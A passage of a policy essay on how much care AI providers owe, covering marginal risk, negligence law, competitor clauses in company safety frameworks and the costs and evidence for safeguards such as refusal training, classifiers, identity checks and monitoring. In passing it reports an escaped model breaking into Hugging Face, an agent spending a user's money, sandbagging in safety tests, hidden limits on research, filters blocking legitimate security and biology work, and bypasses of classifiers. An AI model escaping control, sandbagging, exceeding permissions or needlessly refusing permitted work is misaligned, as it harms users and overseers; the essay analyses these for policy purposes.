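The scam case has two answers because the filter reduces fraud through this model more than it reduces fraud overall. Added risk is the risk a model creates beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The best-known version of this idea in AI policy is "marginal risk", from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any model.

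Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose a method in which the analyst first specifies a threat, then describes how serious it already is without the model and what defences exist. The analyst next gathers evidence of what the model adds and considers how easily defences could adapt. The analyst should also state any uncertainty and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse, they found it insufficient to establish how much open models added to the risk. For example, a phishing study might show that a model writes convincing emails but not account for the many attacks that email services and web browsers block however well the message is written.

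The case for this baseline is strong, because refusing to explain what library books already explain will frustrate students and stop almost no criminals. A provider that ignores what is already available may also focus on the most frightening topics when its model makes a bigger difference elsewhere.

Researchers can measure added risk directly by giving some people a model and comparing them with a control group. In a phishing experiment with 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that 12% clicked the link in an ordinary junk email, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and 54% for tailored emails that AI had produced without human help. The AI therefore did no better than an expert, but it did far better than someone sending junk email could, and it did the work more cheaply. The size of the added risk depends on which kind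 of fraudster the provider is considering.

Evidence about biology is more mixed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group and nearly 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than double.

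In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. This is compatible with the laboratory result, since a model can explain a procedure to someone who still lacks the manual skill to carry it out. But the laboratory result should not reassure a provider much today, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

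Both biology experiments compared people who had AI with people who had none, so they measured how much AI helps beyond the internet. They cannot show how much one provider's model adds when people can easily use a rival's instead. If several models are equally helpful, each could add close to nothing beyond the others, even if AI as a whole adds a lot.

### Pointing to the other providers

Suppose there are ten providers like the one in the scam case, and none has a filter. A filter at any one of them would cost $250,000 and avoid only $200,000 of harm, because most of the fraudsters would move to the other nine. If all ten adopted filters and switching fell to 20%, they would together spend $2,500,000 and avoid $4,000,000 of harm. If each provider instead decided by calculating the effect of its filter alone, none would adopt one, even though each calculation was correct, and the victims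 would be much worse off.

Feldman and Kim trace this result to what a court assumes about the other parties' conduct when it applies the Hand formula to one party. The court can assume either their actual conduct or the conduct that would minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions.

In their example, the injurer can remove a $100 risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. The cheapest arrangement is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing. If the victim instead spends $40 and the injurer does nothing, the injurer is not careless given what the victim actually did, because spending $60 would save only another $50. But the injurer is careless when judged against the cheapest arrangement, because it should have spent $60 to save $100.

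Feldman and Kim think that Hand must have based his rule on the parties' actual conduct in the barge case, although most economic models since the 1970s have assumed efficient conduct. The ten providers are stuck in a wasteful arrangement that none of them has reason to change, and Feldman and Kim show that a rule based on actual conduct can leave parties in that position.

A court that judged each provider against careful rivals would require all ten filters. A provider that installed a filter alone would spend more than it saved, at least until others followed. This is less of a problem when a court requires the filters than when a provider volunteers, because a legal standard applies to all ten providers and gives the others reason to follow. But the standard may never reach people who publish open-weight models anonymously or from abroad. If enough fraudsters could use those models, the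 switching rate might stay above 50% whatever the ten providers did, and the filters would waste money even if all ten had to install them.

If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, the law holds both liable even if either fire alone would have been enough. The comparison with providers is imperfect, because both fires reached the house, whereas a fraudster who used one model did not use the other nine. Still, few people would accept "someone else would have helped him" as an excuse from a person who knowingly helped a thief.

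Added risk can also be a misleading measure over time. If each new model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release, every provider can call its own contribution small. But fifteen such releases will more than double the risk, because each one raises the baseline for the next.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising, but the comparison becomes less realistic every year. It works better for deciding whether a danger deserves attention than for deciding whether one more safeguard would help,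 since criminals can use today's tools.

### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

The leading companies address versions of this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

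Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Its conditions make it stricter than a plain promise to match the competition, but it is easy to be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards. Under the framework, other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguards in a less noticeable way, because its internal safety advisers always consider the baseline risk from those models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it adjusts its requirements, but that duty does not clearly cover this ordinary judgment.

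The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed a model as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's separate document for complying with Californian and EU rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk and has no clause for relaxing them when a competitor is careless.

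Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is looser on this point. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If similar models have few protections, the framework treats the added risk from Google's own release as "likely low". It does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this reasoning. The framework does not list the same consideration for models that might act against their developers' wishes. This makes sense, because a criminal can replace one model with another, but a rival's badly behaved model does not make Google's own any less dangerous.

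Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, takes a different approach from earlier versions, which committed the company to keeping risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

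In its policy, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower. But it promises only to strongly consider pausing if it is not clearly ahead and some competitors are careless, which is the situation that most concerns it in the policy's introduction.

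Anthropic also makes an argument that goes beyond the calculation in the scam case. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is also convenient for any company that wants to keep up, and outsiders can't easily check it. The argument supports continuing with a new model better than it supports leaving out a fraud filter, because adding a filter would hardly make a company fall behind.

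Large providers influence each other, but all these policies treat competitors' behaviour largely as something a company must respond to. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a contagion effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives to act responsibly. If a provider relaxes a safeguard because a rival lacks it, the next company can use the same excuse.

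### Industry custom

Courts often avoid this arithmetic by looking at what similar companies do. Ignoring an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, and following them is usually good evidence of care. Even in the barge case, Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle it.

But custom is not conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the radio forecasts, but neither had a working receiver. Hand held their owner liable, and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

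*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the *T.J. Hooper* case to argue that custom cannot override reasonable practice, and says that tugs commonly went without radios. The trial judge, however, found that nearly all tugs on that coast used them. The rule is well established, but the case does less than its reputation suggests to show that courts readily condemn an industry-wide practice.

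An industry's customs are a less reliable guide to proportionate care when the people at risk have no dealings with the industry. The legal economists William Landes and Richard Posner argued that customers who can bargain over safety will push an industry towards sensible precautions, but strangers cannot. A software firm can ask a model provider for more reliable answers about medicines or switch to another provider. The strangers who receive scam messages can do neither, so a custom of ignoring fraud would be weak evidence of whether filters are worthwhile.

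The AI industry is also small and changes its practices within months. If a few companies set the custom and each may take less care when another does, the customary level of care can fall quickly without anyone having decided that less was enough. Written standards may help. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary ones, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can carry legal weight because courts may use them to judge what is reasonable.

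Industry custom is most useful as evidence that a precaution is practical. If one provider runs a fraud filter and keeps its customers, another will struggle to argue that a similar filter would ruin its product.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives more weight to safety than the Hand formula does. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people their business may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer must reduce a risk unless it can prove that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

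There is no official ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, mentions figures that its nuclear inspectors gave at a public inquiry in the 1980s: costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk.

This duty covers health and safety, not financial fraud, but the scam figures illustrate how much difference the standard makes. With a ratio of two, the provider would have to install the filter even if 60% of fraudsters switched, because it would cost only 1.25 times the harm it avoids. If 20% switched, the provider would also have to add the second layer, which would cost $300,000 and avoid $200,000 in harm. If 60% switched, the second layer would avoid only $100,000, and the provider could refuse to add it.

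Favoring precaution in this way is well justified when a company profits from a risk that strangers bear. It also protects against a company's tendency to exaggerate the cost of a precaution it wants to avoid and understate the danger. Placing the burden of proof on the company helps too, since it has most of the evidence.

The standard fits general-purpose models less well when a precaution itself creates danger. In the clinic case, the provider might stop its model from answering any question about doses. This would prevent some wrong doses, but patients who cannot reach a doctor would lose correct answers, and some of them would be harmed. A rule that counts safety double on one side of the scale should then do so on the other side as well, which brings the provider back to comparing the harms directly. (The proportionality principle in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models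 is a separate standard, tied to systemic risk.)

### Unknown probabilities and catastrophic losses

The scam calculation works because fraud is common enough for a provider to count incidents, estimate losses and see whether a filter changes them. Hand conceded in a 1949 opinion, *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the burden of a precaution is the only one of his three quantities that anyone can ever estimate in numbers, and often not even that. Estimating them is much harder for an event that has never happened.

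Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance that someone uses a model in an attack causing $100 billion of damage. If the annual chance of such an attack is one in 100,000, the safeguard avoids an expected loss of $500,000 a year, far less than it costs. If the chance is one in 100, the avoided loss rises to $500 million a year and easily justifies the cost. The safeguard breaks even at one in 2,500. Providers can't learn from experience whether the true chance is higher or lower than that, because at one in 2,500 there would be a 96% chance of a century without an attack.

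A provider could average the estimates, weighting each by how likely it thinks that estimate is to be right. If it gives the pessimistic estimate only a 5% chance and the optimistic one 95%, the expected saving is about $25 million, and the safeguard passes. Averaging is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on the weight given to the most pessimistic estimate, and people who disagree about that weight have little evidence to persuade each other.

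As the possible loss grows, the formula begins to justify almost any precaution. A one in a billion chance of killing everyone on Earth is an expected loss of about eight lives, before counting future generations. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss has no upper limit under some assumptions about extreme outcomes. The formula would then justify every available precaution, even those that conflict with each other.

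The precautionary principle is a response to this kind of ignorance. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A provider could follow this modest version and still weigh costs. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists and campaigners at Wingspread in Wisconsin, would make those who propose an activity prove that it is acceptable.

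The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks as well. Withholding a model with advanced hacking skills might prevent an attack, but it might also stop defenders from finding the flaws that another attacker will use. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answers with a narrower principle. He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. This is much more defensible, though it will seldom settle an argument about AI. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains, and delay has unacceptable outcomes for patients who are dying now.

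The principle is most persuasive when a precaution leaves the provider able to change course. For example, a provider can host a model itself before deciding whether to publish the weights. If the risks turn out to be smaller than feared, the provider has delayed open access by only a few months.

When losses could be catastrophic, the threat of damages also encourages less care than the Hand formula requires. If a company worth $50 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, the formula includes the full $1 trillion, but the company can lose only $50 billion. Limiting liability by law doesn't solve this. The United States caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could cause.

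Nobody knows how likely these harms are, so the companies' frameworks mainly set thresholds for what a model can do, which their staff can test. If a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, the company must have stronger safeguards before releasing it. The company must still judge whether those safeguards are sufficient, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

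How much care a provider takes also depends on the thresholds it sets. OpenAI's compliance document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of deaths in its main framework. The main framework sets fixed thresholds only for dangers the company can measure. It puts others, such as a model deliberately underperforming in safety tests, on a research list with less settled requirements. A provider that follows such a policy exactly may therefore take less certain precautions against the dangers it understands least.

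## Which precautions work, and what they cost

The fraud filter in the invented example stopped half of the scams, but providers seldom know that figure for a real safeguard. They can measure how often a filter blocks test requests and how many harmless requests it refuses. Measuring how many people it protected is much harder, because a refused fraudster does not report whether he gave up or went elsewhere. Most published numbers are test results, and most come from the companies that built the safeguards.

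### Testing before release

Testing prevents harm only if the provider acts on the results, by fixing a fault, restricting an ability or delaying the release. It can help with misuse and with agents that exceed their instructions, but it is best suited to ordinary failures. A tester can ask thousands of questions about drug doses without guessing what a criminal might try. The provider pays for the tests, and users wait longer for the model.

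CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. Even those tests appeared to lack validity, so they may not have measured the intended danger.

Some companies now put more work into safeguards and testing. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic has also promised US government testers earlier access to its most capable models. More staff and earlier access make good tests more likely, but they don't show that the tests measure the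 right thing.

Test results apply only to the version the provider tested, so in the clinic case they no longer apply to the product once the software firm has removed the warning. A provider that plans to publish a model's weights should also test a copy with the safeguards removed by further training, because some people will run such a version.

### Training the model to refuse

Providers train models to refuse certain requests, mainly to prevent deliberate misuse. This works well against people who ask plainly. In August 2026 OpenAI tested its models on a set of sensitive hacking requests, and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of them (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Removing the separate filters around the model, as OpenAI does for some vetted users, raised the figure only to 2.0%, so the model's training must account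 for nearly all of the refusals.

Training does much less against people who word their requests to get around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a Claude model without added filters refused only 14% of such attempts. The two tests involved different companies, subjects and generations of model, so the exact gap between their results is not very informative. But a low completion rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to determined criminals.

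Refusing is also a poor response in the clinic case, where the patient has a legitimate question. The provider would do better to train the model to ask for missing facts, such as the patient's weight, and to state any uncertainty in the answer itself, because a firm can delete a separate warning more easily than it can rewrite every answer.

A company that builds on a model automatically gets the refusals trained into it, although fine-tuning the model may weaken them. People routinely remove them from open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. This figure does not measure how many crimes were committed with the models, and some people want an unrestricted model for fiction or research.

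### Filters on requests and answers

A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, on filters meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues first wrote down which topics were permitted, such as listing common medicines, and which were forbidden, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many sample requests and answers based on this list, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing and can stop it partway through.

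The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the early version refused many more harmless requests than later versions did, so the company could not have achieved this result in an ordinary product.

In later automated tests of a more practical version, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The 4.4% is a rate per attempt, and a person may make many attempts, which is a good reason to combine filters with account suspension. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that participants in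 a bounty programme found one method that worked across many questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing. A lightweight check of the model's internal calculations screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to computing and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. It calculated the computing figure for a later model, so the comparison with the earlier system's 23.7% is inexact.

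There is weaker evidence that the new system is harder to get past. Testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious gap, a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in substantial detail. Testers had found 13 such gaps in 695,000 attempts on a system of the 2025 design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four gaps on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme got past an intermediate version, though with substantial effort.

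These tests can't show how many attacks the filters have prevented. The number could be zero, because attempts to build such weapons are rare. A provider therefore has to justify the filter by estimating the danger, which is easier when the filter requires 1% more computing than when it requires 24% more.

The results are also a poor guide to fraud, because a scam letter looks like any other letter and is harder to spot than a request to purify a restricted chemical. The hypothetical fraud filter wrongly refused 100,000 requests a year. If the provider received 200 million harmless requests in that time, the error rate would be 0.05%, and a fraud filter that accurate would be hard to build. A provider also can't assume that a strong filter in one area protects another. Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, though it has separate filters for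 some of the subjects on that list.

Filters on the provider's servers can protect every product built on the model if the provider includes them in the version it sells to developers. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. Legitimate users such as hospitals may well want one, but filters won't stop people who run the model to commit fraud, because they will leave them out.

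### Lost uses in medicine, security and research

A few professions receive most refusals, which an average refusal rate hides. Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. It restored answers to everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

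Medicine often relies on knowledge that can also be used to harm people. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. No filter can determine from a request for such knowledge alone whether the person asking wants a treatment or a poison.

When the system blocks a biology question, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. This is gentler than a refusal, but it could cause harm in something like the clinic case. If a filter against biological weapons sends a question about medicines to the weaker model, the patient may be more likely to get a wrong dose.

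In security, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Such safeguards can hinder people who are under attack. When OpenAI's escaped model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the records of the intrusion. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because the requests contained real attack commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which also let them keep the records on their own systems.

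Anthropic classifies analysing records and responding to an intrusion as harmless work that its filters are not meant to block. But it expects its safety margin to block some of this work anyway, and it accepted this so that it could release the model widely. The Hugging Face episode is evidence that filters can cause real-world harm, and it is more concrete than most of the evidence that they prevent it.

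AI researchers had a different complaint, that Fable 5 limited some work on developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. Researchers who unknowingly get a worse answer may build on it, whereas a visible refusal would let them use another tool. Hiding a filter may make it harder to study and evade, but it also leaves honest users no way to discover or challenge a mistake.

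### Identity checks and restricted access

Identity checks help where filters are weak, when the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. They are useful mainly against deliberate misuse of rare and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering fewer restrictions to security specialists who proved their identity. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". By April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

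In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the separate filters for defensive work. An architect at the security company Illumio told Poireault that this fixed the problem Hugging Face's staff had met. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, also gives access to specialised models. The newest completed 95% of the sensitive hacking requests, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the lower tier. This result shows how much ability the checks restore to approved users, but not how well they keep criminals out.

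Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and later expanded it to roughly 200. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners had used a restricted model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. This is better evidence of a real benefit than a test score, but the count comes from the company, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The count also can't show how many attacks would have happened if everyone had received the model.

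In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for vetted specialists, while the company's general models still "block most cyber work". Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm they have certain security controls. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can get only the lowest tier, and the company reviews applicants for the highest with the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data and have people review conversations that its software flags.

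LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that specialists accept closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. This is fairer than general monitoring because members know about it and get something in return, but it is still uncomfortable for a security firm that handles its clients' secrets. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control, which would reduce the problem if reviewers could still see enough to catch misuse.

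Restricting access also harms the defenders who are left out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A large bank will find it easier to complete an application than a volunteer who maintains widely used software in the evenings, although attackers may be just as interested in the volunteer's code.

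Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these checks to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and learn what those customers do. Banks check everyone, but AI companies' programmes cover only people who want sensitive abilities. Writing a persuasive letter is not a sensitive ability, so the scam case would require checks on every user. Those checks would inconvenience fraudsters, though some would buy stolen identities, and would end anonymous use for everyone else.

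Anthropic also limits what approved customers can pass on. A security firm with separate approval may use the model on a client's systems and give the client a finished report, but the client may not send requests to the model. Anthropic has not yet opened applications for products that clients operate themselves. This protects the restriction but delays useful products. Providers that release open weights cannot use such arrangements.

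### Monitoring and suspending accounts

Monitoring can find patterns that no single request reveals. Providers can also run slower, more powerful checks after a conversation than they can while a user is waiting. Anthropic does this to look for attempts to evade its filters.

The scam case closely resembles that of a fraud network in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the network used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and fake-police scams, and that OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), adds that the group used it to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft internal notices. OpenAI doesn't know how much the victims lost, though some fraudsters mentioned losses of thousands of dollars.

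The first lead came from WhatsApp, not from OpenAI's own monitoring. A model provider sees someone writing messages, while a messaging service sees the same account contacting hundreds of strangers, and either activity may look innocent on its own. OpenAI also shared its findings with other companies. Sharing these leads might protect more people than a stricter filter would, without harming honest users when the leads are right. But if a lead is wrong, several companies may ban someone because of one company's mistake.

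OpenAI has published reports of misuse for more than two years, and many concern covert political campaigns. In August 2026 it banned accounts that promoted a fake think tank as part of a Russian campaign. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the campaign appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian campaigns. These reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that the company catches some of it. They cannot show what share it catches, because nobody can count the accounts it missed. They also cannot show that bans kept audiences small, since a campaign may reach few people because it is poorly run.

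A messaging service could provide better evidence by checking whether a group contacted fewer people in the months after a ban or merely switched tools. This would measure the switching that the hypothetical fraud filter's value depended on.

Every user pays for monitoring with some privacy, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. A provider can limit this by letting software do the first screening, keeping flagged conversations longer than others and restricting who may read them. Suspension adds the risk that an honest business loses a service it depends on, so users need a quick way to appeal. (A duty to report threats to the police raises the same concerns more sharply.)

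Monitoring becomes harder when another company delivers the model. Anthropic restricts its vetted programme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations.

### Use policies, contracts and instructions

A use policy lists what customers may not do. Fraudsters will ignore it, but it gives the provider clear grounds to close their accounts. A contract has more influence on a legitimate company, which wants to keep its access and may have to explain a breach to its own customers. These terms are cheap to write but expensive to enforce.

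An enforceable contract might resemble Anthropic's terms for security firms. A firm must apply separately for each service it offers, accept six security commitments and name a responsible company officer. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access. If the provider had set similar terms for medical products, the software firm in the clinic case would have had to describe its assistant, and an officer would have had to sign a promise to keep the warning. These requirements would burden small firms most, so a provider should reserve them for products that can injure people.

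A provider can test whether warnings change what people do. It could show a warning about drug doses to a random half of users, then compare how many in each half say they will ask a pharmacist before taking the medicine. If there is no difference, the warning may still help the provider in court, but it has not made patients any safer. A positive result would show only that the warning changed what people say they will do, so a careful provider would also check what they did.

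Instructions to downstream companies cost little and mainly prevent accidents. For example, a company that reads Anthropic's published list of what its cybersecurity filters do and don't cover knows not to rely on them against scams. A provider should similarly tell medical customers how often its model gets doses wrong.

OpenAI advises customers to run AI agents in isolated environments with narrow permissions. The Illumio architect praised this advice but stressed that the enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Customers therefore have to do most of the enforcement themselves. Instructions to customers are also one of the few measures that remain usable after an open release, because a hospital that downloads a model can follow them as easily as one that rents it.

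### Responding to incidents

Incident response limits harm from faults and misuse that earlier measures missed. Kierans and colleagues draw on cybersecurity, where developers have a duty to monitor their software and repair flaws after release. A provider can do this for a model on its own servers. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its most advanced models after the Hugging Face breach.

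Responses to an incident can disrupt access for people who had no part in it. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it and Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

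Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The added risk alone may not have justified flagging those requests. The filter is easier to justify if it helped restore a model that many people needed, or if similar techniques might later have exposed something worse. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that the researchers reported.

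Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to avoid treating every bypass as an emergency. The scale rates how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. A bypass that adds nothing gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but is harmless now that every scanner detects it.

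The scale would help a provider respond in proportion, though it covers only cybersecurity. The clinic case needs a simpler system, in which a doctor can report a wrong dose, someone at the provider reads the report the same day, and the provider warns every company with a medical product.

In both invented cases, the model runs on the provider's own servers. The last column shows what each measure could still do if the provider had published the weights.

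| Measure | Clinic case | Scam case | If the weights were open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Strong: can reveal wrong doses before any patient sees one | Weak: the model writes well, as intended | Still useful, and the last chance to reconsider the release |
| Training | Can improve doses and put doubts in the answer itself | Stops plain requests for help with fraud, but not disguised ones | Remains until someone trains it away |
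| Filters | Could catch some dangerous doses, but may block good advice | Worthwhile if few fraudsters switch and few honest letters get blocked | Only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Identity checks | Useful for approving medical products, not patients | Would burden every user, and fraudsters can buy identities | None |
| Monitoring and suspension | Can reveal a missing warning, but sudden suspension may harm patients | Strong, especially with leads from messaging services | None |
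| Policies and contracts | Strong if the provider checks that the warning stays | Weak, except as grounds for closing accounts | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Instructions to downstream companies | Cheap, and useful to a firm and clinic that follow them | Little use when the customer is the fraudster | Still useful to careful users |
| Incident response | Can correct the dose for everyone and warn other medical firms | Can close accounts and alert other companies, often after victims have paid | Warnings and new versions that users may ignore |

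## Dividing the cost among several responsible parties

When precautions fail, or nobody takes them, somebody has to bear the loss. In the clinic case, each of the three companies can truthfully say that the patient would probably have been fine if one of the others had done its job. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described much the same difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. Officials' decisions pass through so many people that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

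The firm's carelessness doesn't make the clinic any less careless, so their shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. But someone must bear every dollar of a $1,000,000 loss, and the patient bears whatever the companies don't pay.

### Setting each party's share

Under comparative fault, the jury gives each careless party a percentage of the responsibility, including the injured person if that person was careless. American states differ on how much a careless plaintiff can recover. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts 12 states that only reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large. Another 33 do the same for smaller shares but award nothing once the plaintiff's share reaches 50% (ten states) or 51% (23 states). Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia award nothing to a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault.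 If a jury put 10% of the fault on the patient in the clinic case, the patient would lose $100,000 of the $1,000,000 in damages in most of the country and all of it in Virginia.

Haykel thinks these rules could leave many people harmed by AI agents with nothing. The journalist whose money OpenAI's Operator spent on eggs had logged the agent into his grocery account. A developer could argue that this made him at least half at fault, and in most states a few percentage points around 50% would then determine whether he could recover anything.

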